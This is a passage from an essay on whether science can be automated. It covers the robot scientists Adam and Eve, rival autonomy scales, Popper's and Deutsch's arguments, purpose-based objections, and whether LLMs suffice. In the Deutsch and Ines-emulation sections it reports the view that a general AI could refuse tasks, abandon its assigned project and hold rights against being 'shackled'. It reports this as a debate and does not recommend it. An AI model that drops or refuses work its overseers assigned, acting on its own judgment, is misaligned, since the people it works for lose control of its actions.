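To illustrate the last step with invented figures, suppose Adam gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true. The predicted change in growth would appear 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If the change appears, the probability rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If a second, independent experiment has the same result, it rises to about 95%.

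King's group described a first version of the machine in *Nature* in 2004. It worked on genes whose functions biologists already knew, so its builders could check its answers. Choosing experiments based on both their price and what they would reveal cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. This strategy performed about as well as people did on the same problem.

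*The Automation of Science*, the group's 2009 report in *Science*, presented the new discoveries. Adam had tested twenty hypotheses about the genes for thirteen orphan enzymes, and its results supported twelve that had no previous evidence. Growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the researchers checked some conclusions by hand. Adam had linked three genes to one enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. The researchers purified the protein that each gene makes and confirmed that it acted as that enzyme. They also searched the literature and found strong earlier evidence for six of the twenty hypotheses, which was missing from the database Adam had used. Those six were a useful check on Adam's method, but they also showed that it could treat a gene's function as unknown when the evidence was only missing from its database.

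Adam needed very little human help while it ran. In an essay for the OECD, King, Peter and Courtney write that technicians only had to add supplies and remove waste. Adam planned each day's work without anyone having to interpret the previous day's results. The LessWrong commenter nevertheless gave the same verdict on King's group as on the equation-finders. That seems too harsh, because Adam chose its own observations, whereas BACON depended on a table that somebody had filled in. But people had decided that growth experiments could answer questions about genes, and King acknowledges that Adam could choose only among experiments of that kind.

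### Eve and the laboratories that followed

King's second robot, Eve, which his group described in 2015, looked for drugs, and its loop had less to do with explanation. Eve first tested a library of compounds one by one, as drug companies usually do, and then retested the promising ones to remove false positives. In its third mode, it used the results to learn a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. It then tested new compounds with high predicted activity, corrected the formula and repeated the process. King and his co-authors calculated that in most circumstances this saved enough time and material to make it a better choice than testing every compound.

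Its most significant finding concerned triclosan, an antimicrobial chemical common in toothpaste. According to *Genesis* (2024), a paper from King's group about a later robot, triclosan blocks an enzyme in two species of malaria parasite, including forms that resist existing drugs. That makes triclosan a lead for drug developers, who would still have to test whether it cures malaria in people.

King considers Adam the forerunner of the AI Scientist, because it tested explicit explanations, and Eve the forerunner of the self-driving laboratory, where software chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. The distinction isn't sharp, since Eve's formula was also a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Still, a formula may predict which compounds will work without explaining why.

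### King's classes and levels

King's 2026 survey sorts the systems in use into overlapping classes. A scientific assistant helps with particular activities, such as searching the literature, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out a chain of steps on a computer. A self-driving laboratory runs the experimental loop on physical materials. An AI Scientist draws on scientific knowledge, forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results, and revises its hypotheses or theories.

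King thinks people use the term "AI Scientist" too freely and wants to restrict it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is among the most successful scientific programs ever written, but he classes it as a predictor because people chose its problem, its training data, the form of its answers and the measure of success. He also says that an LLM which writes a research paper "is not necessarily an AI Scientist", since it may produce plausible text that no experiment supports. His definition allows experiments on a computer, so a system without robots could qualify if it really tested and revised its ideas.

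Separately from the classes, King grades autonomy, meaning how little people intervene:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates or searches on request | All the scientific work |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2 | Connects several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass information between steps |
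| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model | Set the question, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field, including its subsidiary questions | Set the main goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery |

Adam fits level 3 best, because its builders fixed both the type of question and the type of experiment. King insists that the levels do not measure merit, since a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system might spend years producing errors. He wants evaluators to work out a system's level from a record of what people did, weighing each intervention by its importance. Replacing a bottle of chemicals, for example, contributes much less than quietly repairing the machine's reasoning.

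### Doing the work and judging it

Many groups have published rival scales. Takahashi (2024), in *科学AIの自律性レベル* ("Autonomy levels of scientific AI"), proposes seven levels for experimental science, modelled on those for self-driving cars. He reasons that if AI is a technology of automation, it is useful in proportion to how much it reduces the need for human operation and instruction. King does not think more autonomy is always better, and where mistakes are dangerous he would prefer a supervised machine to an unrestricted one that produced the same science.

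The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a scale from L0 to L4 that distinguishes doing a task from having the authority to judge whether the result is valid. At L2 the AI does substantial work, perhaps a whole chain of tasks, while people check the results and decide what to accept. At L3 the AI leads, and its results are credible enough that people don't have to check every important step.

The same system can be rated differently on the two scales. The AI Scientist is a 2024 LLM-based program that devises machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2, because people still have to judge whether its papers are valid and new. King's description of level 3 seems to fit it, since it chooses, runs and analyses experiments within limits that people set, though he rates its ability to revise its ideas as only partial. The difference is more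 than one of numbering, because a system can rise on one scale without rising on the other. If The AI Scientist became so reliable that people stopped checking its papers, it could rise to L3 with no change in its King level. If its developers let it work across a whole field and set its own subsidiary questions, it could rise to King's level 4 but would stay at L2 as long as people had to check the results.

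A claim that a system has reached "level 4" therefore means little without the name of the scale. *AutoResearch AI* treats L4 as a distant upper limit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses L4 for any closed-loop system, and identifies nine such systems among the 24 working ones it examines. The top level in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) requires both independence from people and unprecedented discoveries, so it combines autonomy and quality, two things King tries to keep separate.

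### A definition by input and output

FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* gives a definition by Andrew White, a co-founder of the research organisation, that is based on the machine's input and output rather than its inner workings. The input is a general direction of discovery. The output is experimental results, an analysis and a paper describing a novel discovery, good enough to pass peer review in a specific field.

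Adam would fail White's test, because its builders gave it a narrow type of question and wrote the paper themselves. A system that guessed the right answer at its first attempt might pass without ever revising a hypothesis, and King would have to ask whether it could have recovered from a wrong guess. White's test is easier to apply, since an outsider needs to see only the system's input and output. But it relies on peer review, and referees seldom repeat the experiments and may accept a paper that is wrong. FutureHouse wrote on an undated page that no system, including its own, had fully met the definition. FutureHouse also leaves the largest choice to people, who supply a "Quest" such as working out how the human brain functions.

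### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The Nobel Turing Challenge sets a much higher standard for the result. Its goal is to develop, by 2050, highly autonomous AI systems that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The challenge grew out of a workshop in London in February 2020, and the biologist Hiroaki Kitano later gave it its present form. The name also alludes to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Imitating a scientist would not be enough to meet the challenge, however, because the machine has to make a discovery that survives experiment or proof.

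King would require the machine to make an important new discovery and to supply the decisive idea itself. The discovery would need independent confirmation and a full record of human involvement, and the machine would have to repeat the achievement on other problems to guard against luck. It would not have to win a prize. AlphaFold shows why the record of human involvement matters. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the quality of the result is not in dispute, but people had set the problem and designed the method.

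Some alternatives are easier to meet. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test" that a team of people and machines could also pass. This would reward useful collaboration, but passing would be much weaker evidence of automation, because the people on the team might have had the decisive idea. *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist* (2024) proposes testing whether a machine can rediscover seven landmark results without access to what people know about them, and compares this to beating an amateur at the board game Go before taking on the champion. King accepts that rediscovery can show competence but not creativity, since the answer may have been in the training data or the design of the test. Kepler's work, for example, would be especially hard to keep out of the training data of an LLM trained on much of the internet.

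### The objection that machines do only routine science

In June 2009, two months after the Adam report appeared, *Science* published a letter from the physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams. They wrote that Adam's builders were "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". They drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which solves puzzles within an accepted framework, and revolutionary science, which replaces the framework. Adam's builders understood the physicists to be claiming that normal science adds little to knowledge, and that machines will never do revolutionary science because there is no possible "mechanism" for it.

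In August, Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, including King, replied in *Make way for robot scientists* (2009) that the first claim dismissed the vast bulk of science as unimportant. They agreed that machines could not yet do revolutionary science, and recalled that they had called Adam's own results "modest" but "not trivial". But they argued that some critics' failure to imagine a mechanism did not prove that none existed. They noted that chess programs had improved gradually from weak play to world championship level, and thought scientific ability lay on a similar continuum, from robot scientists through most human scientists to Darwin and Newton. People and machines, they added, might together achieve revolutions that neither could alone.

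The reply is convincing about normal science. Nobody could understand yeast without thousands of results as modest as Adam's. The chess comparison is weaker, because a beginner and a champion play by the same rules. Anderson and Abrahams thought that a scientific revolution changes the rules, so assuming a continuum assumes the point in dispute. King concedes more in his 2026 survey. He writes that for higher autonomy, a machine must be able to change how it represents a problem as well as carry out longer chains of steps, and he calls inventing new concepts an unresolved challenge. He also complains that paper-writing systems lack true scientific insight, which he says ultimately demands such things as paradigm shifts. If that were the standard, the 2009 reply would lose much of its force, because Adam never produced a paradigm shift, and neither do most scientists.

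### What a complete cycle may lack

A machine can meet the cycle definition and still be slow, because its experiments may be the bottleneck. If it studies yeast, for example, it has to wait several days for the yeast to grow, however quickly it plans. It can run many experiments in parallel, but this only helps when no experiment depends on the result of another.

The cycle may also be trivial. A robot could repeatedly form, test and revise hypotheses about which of a hundred dyes fades fastest on a windowsill without learning anything of interest. Another system may run the whole cycle without reliable evidence that its results are right. Ding and colleagues found nine closed-loop systems and judged seven to be mechanical re-runs. For an eighth, the only evidence of success was its own authors' report. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates LLM agents, had outside validation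 in its loop. These counts are rough, since a second reader agreed less often about autonomy than about simpler matters, such as whether the developers had released their code.

A machine that doesn't run the cycle may do more for science than one that does. AlphaFold's creators have released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, and any biologist can look one up instead of spending months on an experiment. Eve also did valuable work outside the cycle when researchers used it to test claims from published papers on breast cancer. They found significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable, but evidence for only 22 that the result held up under changed conditions. By the cycle definition, this was a lesser achievement than a robot's own discovery about fading dyes, because the hypotheses all came from other people's papers.

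Predicting the pace of science also requires knowing what it takes to start another loop. King points out that a platform may need months of expert programming for each new type of experiment. If so, the number of loops depends on how many experts can build them. The shortage of people that Karnofsky expected machines to remove would then still limit research, even if every machine ran its own cycle without help.

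## The view that science cannot be automated, even if a machine could do it

The task definition and the cycle definition both treat automated science as something engineers could one day achieve. Some people disagree, even though they accept that a machine might make discoveries as good as any scientist's. They may think that "automation" is the wrong word for what such a machine would do, that discovery is too unpredictable to automate, or that science would lose its purpose if people stopped doing it.

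### A digital copy of a scientist

Suppose engineers scan the brain of a biologist named Ines and run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy remembers her doctorate and her quarrel with a colleague about why cells age. When it notices something odd in the data, it drops the project its owners assigned and investigates that instead. JWS had this kind of emulation in mind when objecting to the word "automation" in the 2024 forum exchange.

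If Ines's laboratory had hired a second biologist, nobody would say that it had automated its research. The copy does the same work as a new colleague would, in the same way and for its own reasons. The main difference is that it runs on silicon. A running loom doesn't need anyone to think about weaving, but the laboratory's research still needs someone to think about it, and the copy does that.

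The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, extends this view to every machine that could do science. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following Karl Popper, he argues that anything that thinks must do so in fundamentally the same way, by making guesses and criticising them. He therefore calls all such entities people, whether biological or artificial. A general AI could refuse a task, or decide in the middle of a chess game to play for the most interesting position instead of a win. He calls existing programs Totally Obedient Morons (TOMs), a term he takes from introductory books on computers. On this view, any machine that could do science would be a colleague rather than a form of automation.

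The emulation is the best example for this argument because it copies a person. The robot scientist Adam formed and tested new hypotheses about yeast, though it had no memories of a doctorate and could not refuse the work. Deutsch could reply that Adam's builders did the creative part, but he would have to show this for each machine, and the example of Ines doesn't help him do so. The task definition would count the work of both the emulation and Adam as automated, and Musslick and colleagues, who include one of Adam's builders, apply the word to scientific inquiry as readily as to industry.

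Calling the copy a person has practical consequences. Deutsch wants general AIs to have full human rights. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, a summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, lists among his points that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. If the law gave AGIs these rights, the laboratory could not simply run a thousand copies of Ines and put them to work. Deutsch also points out that an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware the copy runs on. Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which owners spend their savings on running more AI researchers, would then depend on whether those researchers agreed to the work and what they charged. Legal rights could therefore slow the loop, which a change in vocabulary alone could not do.

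### The argument from unpredictability

JWS also drew on Popper and Deutsch for an argument that automating science is "in some sense" impossible. Written out, it runs:

1. Nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.
2. Science is the growth of knowledge.
3. Nobody can automate what nobody can predict.
4. Therefore, nobody can automate science.

Premise 1 comes from Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was attacking "historicism", the belief that scholars can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps in Popper's preface:

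- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
- Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
- Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
- A theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is therefore impossible.
- Historicism therefore fails.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and limited resources of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

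Popper found the claim about scientific knowledge convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but conceded that this was not a proof. He offered a formal proof, about a predictor trying to forecast its own results, in *The Open Universe* (1982). In the passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, Popper says that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can do this by scientific methods. The philosopher Izolda Takács traces the argument to papers Popper wrote in 1950, and says he derived it from the logician Kurt Gödel's work.

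Popper's proof is complicated, but a simple device shows the kind of limit he had in mind. At eleven o'clock, a machine has to write down whether its lamp will be on at noon. Its wiring then sets the lamp to the opposite of whatever it wrote, so its forecast is always wrong. A second machine that kept its forecast secret could be right every day, because its forecast would not affect the lamp. Scientists are in a similar position to the first machine, because anyone who forecast a discovery in full detail would already have made it.

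Popper therefore held that neither human scientists nor calculating machines can predict their own results. Because this limit applies to both, it is no reason to think that only humans can produce results.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of the content of a discovery, though perhaps only because of what the words mean. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes this objection with the example of a professor who tells a class they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, if "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, nobody can have it now, but people may still predict something about what others will come to accept. The article mentions people at the start of the twentieth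 century who predicted television without knowing how to build one. Popper himself allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under certain conditions. The managers of a drug laboratory may have a good idea of how many compounds in ten thousand will pass the first test, even though they can't say which one will work.

Premise 2 leaves out work such as teaching and rechecking old results. This matters little, because the argument still applies to the part of science that adds new knowledge.

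To test premise 3, imagine a programmer who plays chess moderately well and writes a program that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. In one game, the program gives up its queen. She thinks this is a bug, but the program wins eleven moves later. She could have been sure of predicting the move only by doing the program's calculations herself, which amounts to running it. Even so, every step followed from the previous one by rules she wrote. Given the same position, search time and random numbers, the program will give up its queen again. The process was mechanical and its output surprised its author, so premise 3 is false.

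The premise confuses knowing a procedure with knowing its result. Automating a process requires a procedure that a machine can follow, but nobody has to know the result in advance. People often automate a calculation because they don't know the answer.

Deutsch accepts that a process can be both mechanical and unpredictable. He writes that even a general AI could be deterministic, meaning that its starting state would fix everything it later did, although its choices would be hard to predict without running it. He also thinks such a machine is possible, so it is a misreading to cite him for the view that machines can't do science. In *Creative blocks*, an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that the laws of physics imply the "universality of computation". This means that a computer can in principle emulate, in as much detail as anyone wants, whatever those laws require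 physical objects to do, including brains. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he told his audience that general AI was inevitable, although very hard and with no sign of being imminent.

### A search without a fixed goal

Deutsch's writings suggest a better argument, that the obstacle to automating science is its lack of a fixed goal. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal. The programmer in the example could not foresee the loss of the queen, but she could have proved beforehand that her program would never invent a new game. Deutsch thinks that, without running a general AI, nobody could prove there was some thought it would never have. It would choose its own objectives and revise them as it learned. If science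 works like that, programmers have no fixed test of success, such as checkmate, to train a machine towards.

The chess program is not a counterexample to this argument, which has some support from the history of science. Johannes Kepler tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, but his lasting results were laws about the shapes and timing of orbits. A program that scored every idea by how well it fitted the solids might have discarded those laws.

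But Deutsch's account of human evolution counts against his conclusion. He argues that the ability to innovate gave our ancestors almost no advantage, because for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone innovated. He thinks their brains evolved because copying the knowledge of their elders helped their genes survive. If so, natural selection produced brains that could do physics without ever selecting for that ability. Training towards a fixed objective might likewise produce a machine that can set its own objectives. Deutsch considers evolving a general AI in a virtual environment, and objects that this would cause vast suffering and might end in a culture that never changes, but neither is a reason to think it impossible.

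The emulation is another difficulty for the argument, because engineers who copied Ines's brain would not have to define success in science. They would have copied whatever leads her to choose one goal over another. Whether they would then have automated science or made a new scientist again depends on what "automate" means.

### Whether discovery follows a method

Long before there were computers, philosophers were arguing about whether discovery has a method. Francis Bacon, after whom the program BACON is named, and John Stuart Mill thought it does, but William Whewell, Popper and Carl Hempel denied it. If there is no method, it isn't obvious what a programmer could tell a machine to do.

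In *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985), Hempel doubted that computers could invent the new concepts that major theories need. He had long argued that no mechanical rules lead from data to theories, because theories contain terms that the data do not. In 1800, for instance, chemists could record the weights of substances that combined with one another, but nobody had weighed an atom. A program that looked for formulas connecting those weights might find useful regularities, but it is harder to see how it could arrive at the concept of an atom, since no formula made up of weights expresses that concept.

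Herbert Simon, one of BACON's developers, thought scientific discovery was a case of ordinary human problem solving. He had argued this in several papers before *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, in which he, Langley and Bradshaw asked whether discovery needs a theory of its own. His main evidence in the earlier papers was programs that found patterns in simple sequences by using heuristics to search selectively. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, a program could try endless formulas to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, but one heuristic is to look at the differences between neighbouring numbers. These are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which double each time, so the next number should be 33. People use this heuristic even though it fails on many other sequences.

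In the chapter before Hempel's in the same 1985 volume, Bruce Buchanan, a developer of DENDRAL, proposed that researchers look for heuristics that produce plausible hypotheses instead of a method that produces true ones. Someone could then agree with Popper that no method guarantees a discovery and still write a program that makes discoveries. Two years later Simon and his colleagues published a book about their programs. Thagard, in *Computerized Creativity*, reviewed it as an answer to people who say that a computer will never do anything really creative, such as discovering the theory of relativity. He thought the book showed how fruitful the computational approach could be, and that there is nothing mysterious about creativity.

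Simon's case is convincing against anyone who thinks discovery is beyond explanation, but it only partly answers Hempel. BACON's new quantities were all formulas that combined columns of data people had supplied. A programmer could go further and let a program test the hypothesis that every pea plant carries two copies of something unseen and passes one to each of its offspring. The program could then check whether this explains the proportions of tall and short plants, which is roughly how Gregor Mendel explained them. It would be using a concept that does not occur in the data, so Hempel's obstacle is not absolute. But the programmer would have supplied the idea that unseen things may come in pairs, and only experiments can show how much of that help a machine can do without.

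Deutsch agrees with Simon that seeking understanding means searching a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively. But he thinks the searcher also has to create the objectives along the way, whereas BACON's test of success, a column of constant values, stayed the same throughout.

### Science as something people do

People who argue from purpose accept that machines may be able to do research, but question why anyone would want to hand it over to them. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, the astrophysicist David Hogg (2026) accepts that LLMs are beginning to design, carry out, write up and referee projects on the data-science side of his field. But he is uncomfortable when colleagues say that an LLM can do some task "better than a graduate student". He thinks they are treating students as a means of getting work done, when students are there to learn. The most generous reading he considers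 is that an LLM beats a graduate student the way a calculator beats a child at long division. He rejects this comparison because children need to do long division at most once, to learn the concept, whereas writing code and reading the literature are exactly what doctoral students should be doing.

Hogg's boldest claim is "We don't do astrophysics to find out the answers". He argues that anyone able to get a doctorate in astrophysics could earn enough in another career to pay several astrophysicists, who together would get the answers sooner. Jim Simons, for example, ran a successful hedge fund and, in Hogg's estimate, was partly responsible for more results than any astrophysicist. People who choose to do the research themselves must therefore want to do it. If a machine did it for them, they would have the answers without the work they had chosen.

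This doesn't show that astrophysicists are indifferent to the answers. A keen cook may turn down a free restaurant meal and still care how dinner tastes. Hogg also admits that he assumes astrophysicists are rational, which he doubts because they could earn more elsewhere.

Hogg also limits the argument by contrasting astrophysics with sciences whose results have practical uses, which he calls "clinical value". Nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old, but a drug may fail if biologists are wrong about how two proteins interact. He allows that in such sciences there may be room for debate about whether the results matter more than the people who produce them. A patient needs the drug to work and probably cares very little who discovered it. The argument is therefore weakest in medicine and technology, where automation could have its largest effects.

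In *Automating science* (2026), Konrad Hinsen, who works at a French research centre for molecular biophysics, gives a reason that also applies to useful science. He describes science as a collective process for accumulating reliable knowledge, and argues that books and databases hold only part of that knowledge, while the rest is in the skills of practising scientists. He writes that nobody can learn chemistry from books alone, and that if every chemist died, the books would become as unintelligible as ancient documents in a script nobody can read.

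Hinsen then imagines a network of computers and robots that does all research and answers people's questions. At first, human experts could inspect it and tell everyone else whether to trust it. But a few decades later, no human scientists would be left. He asks why people's grandchildren should trust the network, and who would keep it running.

People can judge knowledge by using it, which partly answers Hinsen's worry. He says that the best evidence for Newton's mechanics is the amount of technology that relies on it, and a passenger can learn that trains are safe without studying mechanics. But a practical test may come too late if a drug causes harm only after twenty years, and somebody has to know which tests to run. Hinsen's worry is therefore reasonable for a world with no human scientists, but much weaker for one that keeps enough of them to check the machine. He says that nobody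 who talks about automating science proposes the extreme version. Karnofsky's PASTA comes close, though. Hinsen accepts the word "automation" for narrower tasks, such as DNA sequencing. He asks only that people who discuss automating science say which parts the machine would do and which parts humans would do.

Others object to losing understanding. Chirag Shah (2026), in *In defense of (human-led) science*, fears a world with "papers but not understanding, discoveries but not discoverers". He expects automation technology to keep improving and calls on institutions to deliberately keep people in charge. His argument is about what people should do and gives no reason to think machines will fail.

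Some philosophers doubt that understanding has to be human. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want to turn aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer can pursue, defined without reference to people. If they succeeded, a machine might understand its discoveries even if people did not. Brandon Boesch's essay *More-than-human science* raises the possibility that AI might learn things human brains can't grasp. Deutsch rejects this because he thinks the brain is also a universal computer and that technology can make up for its limited speed and memory. Hogg allows that if truly intelligent machines started doing astrophysics, the work would probably be for their sake too, so astrophysics done by Ines's copy might still serve its purpose.

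### Words and expectations

Legal rights aside, the objection based on the digital copy is a disagreement about what a word means, like the one between Ruth and Daniel, and accepting it would not change any forecast.

Popper's argument can be a reason to make a forecast less certain, which is a different effect from the one JWS suggested. If a machine that can do science depends on an idea nobody has had yet, nobody can work out in detail what that idea is, and it might arrive next year or in fifty years.

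If scientists and their funders accept the argument from purpose, astronomy departments might go on training students for work that machines could do, while drug companies might stop. Hogg also expects that if machines flood the literature with papers, researchers will have to do an enormous and possibly unsustainable amount of checking, because they have a duty to cite relevant work but can't cite what they don't trust. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), a reply to Hogg, is more hopeful. It distinguishes "writing science" from "doing science" and predicts that if AI takes over most of the writing, astrophysicists will have to specialise in doing science.

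Deutsch's claim about goals is the easiest to test on machines. He expects that developers who want a general AI will have to stop training programs to meet a fixed objective. If he is right, systems trained that way should keep getting better at problems with a known test of success, but remain poor at finding better problems. It would count against him if such a system repeatedly dropped its original question for one that specialists later judged more fruitful.

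## Whether large language models are enough, or another kind of AI is needed

Byrnes's third reading of JWS's doubt was that future LLMs will not be able to do science, even if other kinds of AI can. Some prominent AI researchers hold this view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in every domain, including science. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, not just larger versions of today's systems. Chollet and Byrnes also think LLMs lack something that research needs, though each of the three stresses a different ability. Their opponents expect developers to fill the gaps by giving LLMs more training, tools and time.

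### Predicting words and modelling the world

Predicting the next word works because a vocabulary is finite, so an LLM can give every possible word a probability. LeCun worked for more than ten years on similar predictions for video and found them much harder. No network can list all the frames that might come next, and many of their details don't follow from anything in the earlier frames. Scientists get round this problem by leaving out what they can't predict. The ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, and ignores where each molecule is. LeCun thinks science is about finding representations like this one. For example, the apparent backward motion of planets in the sky makes sense once astronomers treat the Earth as another planet, which sometimes overtakes the others.

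LeCun also thinks a researcher needs a world model, meaning something that predicts how a proposed action would change the current state of the world. A chemist with a good one could try out thousands of reactions in it, or search for the steps that lead to a desired compound. According to LeCun, a pure LLM does no such search and just produces one word after another. Developers can cover some of its gaps by paying experts to write example answers, but they can't cover every question people might ask. The LLM may give a nonsensical answer to a question unlike any in its training, and researchers spend much of their time on such questions.

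LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to summarise its observations and another to predict the next summary instead of the next frame. The main difficulty is that the first network may learn to give everything the same summary, which makes prediction easy but useless. LeCun describes a general model of this kind that could serve many sciences as still a hope.

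### An experiment with planets

Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, and Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also arrive at something like Newton's force. They proceeded as follows:

1. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, and wrote each one down as a sequence of positions a week or six months apart.
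2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. On solar systems that were new to it, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.
3. They gave the trained network examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. If it had organised its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities, it should have needed only a few examples.
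4. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's answers followed.

Newton's law of gravitation makes the force between two bodies proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the network's answers fitted cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and for another they fitted sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Five samples produced five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search for a formula found Newton's law every time.

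The network seems to have learned rules of thumb, each of which works for some orbits. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned about as much of the board as its original training required.

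These experiments are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of causes, but they are weaker evidence about LLMs. The orbit network was small and was trained only on positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions contained little information about that mass, which is part of Newton's formula. The comparison model was given the mass directly. This difference might explain some of the orbit network's errors, but it hardly explains why the network's force didn't depend on distance.

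The design of the network also matters. An earlier group had recovered the law of gravitation using another type of network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which tries to explain the transformer's failure, argues that a transformer's inductive biases, or tendencies to favor some patterns over others, guide what it learns about the world. But anyone who builds in the laws of motion has already done part of Newton's work, much as the people who gave BACON its columns had done part of Kepler's.

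### Learning a subject from its textbook

Byrnes doubts that an LLM could master a subject missing from its training data. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from an LLM's training data. The trained model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can consult while it works. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further. He says that nobody has run the experiment.

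Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand an eigenvector without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. An LLM produces each word, or piece of a word, in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. If understanding eigenvectors takes more consecutive steps than there are layers, one pass is not enough. The model can write notes to itself, but Byrnes argues that it reads them "with fresh eyes" at each new pass, and that they are as meaningless to it as the textbook was.

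A student's brain, by contrast, changes while she studies. After a few weeks, she begins to understand sentences that meant nothing to her on the first day. Her later notes would hardly have helped her that day, because she would still have needed the weeks of learning. Research that produces new concepts requires this ability to change while learning, because no training data contains those concepts yet.

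A commenter agreed that the LLMs of the time would fail the test, but thought later ones might pass. When a model writes down a conclusion, its early layers can use it on the next pass, so the number of layers no longer limits how long a chain of reasoning can be. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to notice when it hasn't understood something and try a different explanation. The commenter added that this could be messy and inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. Byrnes answered that notes only make the textbook longer, and that no text, however long, could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered the subject.

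That is a very strong claim, and his argument doesn't prove it. Nobody knows how many consecutive steps it takes to understand an eigenvector, or how much good notes could reduce the number needed in any one pass. He has some indirect evidence, though. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would be odd if their models could easily pick up new subjects as they worked. He also says LLMs are more likely to fail on large private programs whose complications appear nowhere on the internet.

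Developers could also let the network's parameters change as it learns. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method in which one model serves as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher has an expert's demonstration in its context window, and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's predictions on answers the student has produced. This stores in the parameters what the model could previously do only with the demonstration in its context. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that the learning would then come from the program that collects the data and retrains the network, and that his post didn't address whether such a system could work. His post may therefore be right about an LLM with fixed parameters without settling what developers could build with one.

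### Chollet's puzzles and games

Chollet thinks LLMs lack the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, which he regards as the point of general intelligence. Research constantly demands this ability. A system can become highly skilled through a huge amount of practice without getting any better at learning new skills.

His ARC puzzles, introduced in 2019, test this ability by showing a few examples of a rule for changing coloured grids and asking the solver to apply the rule to another grid. During a public contest in 2024, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, concluded that "new ideas are still needed to build AGI". It also said that a brute-force search through possible programs could have scored 49% as early as 2020, so the puzzles had partly been measuring something other than this ability. By July 2026, Anthropic's LLM Claude Opus 5 had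 scored 97.5% on the original set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

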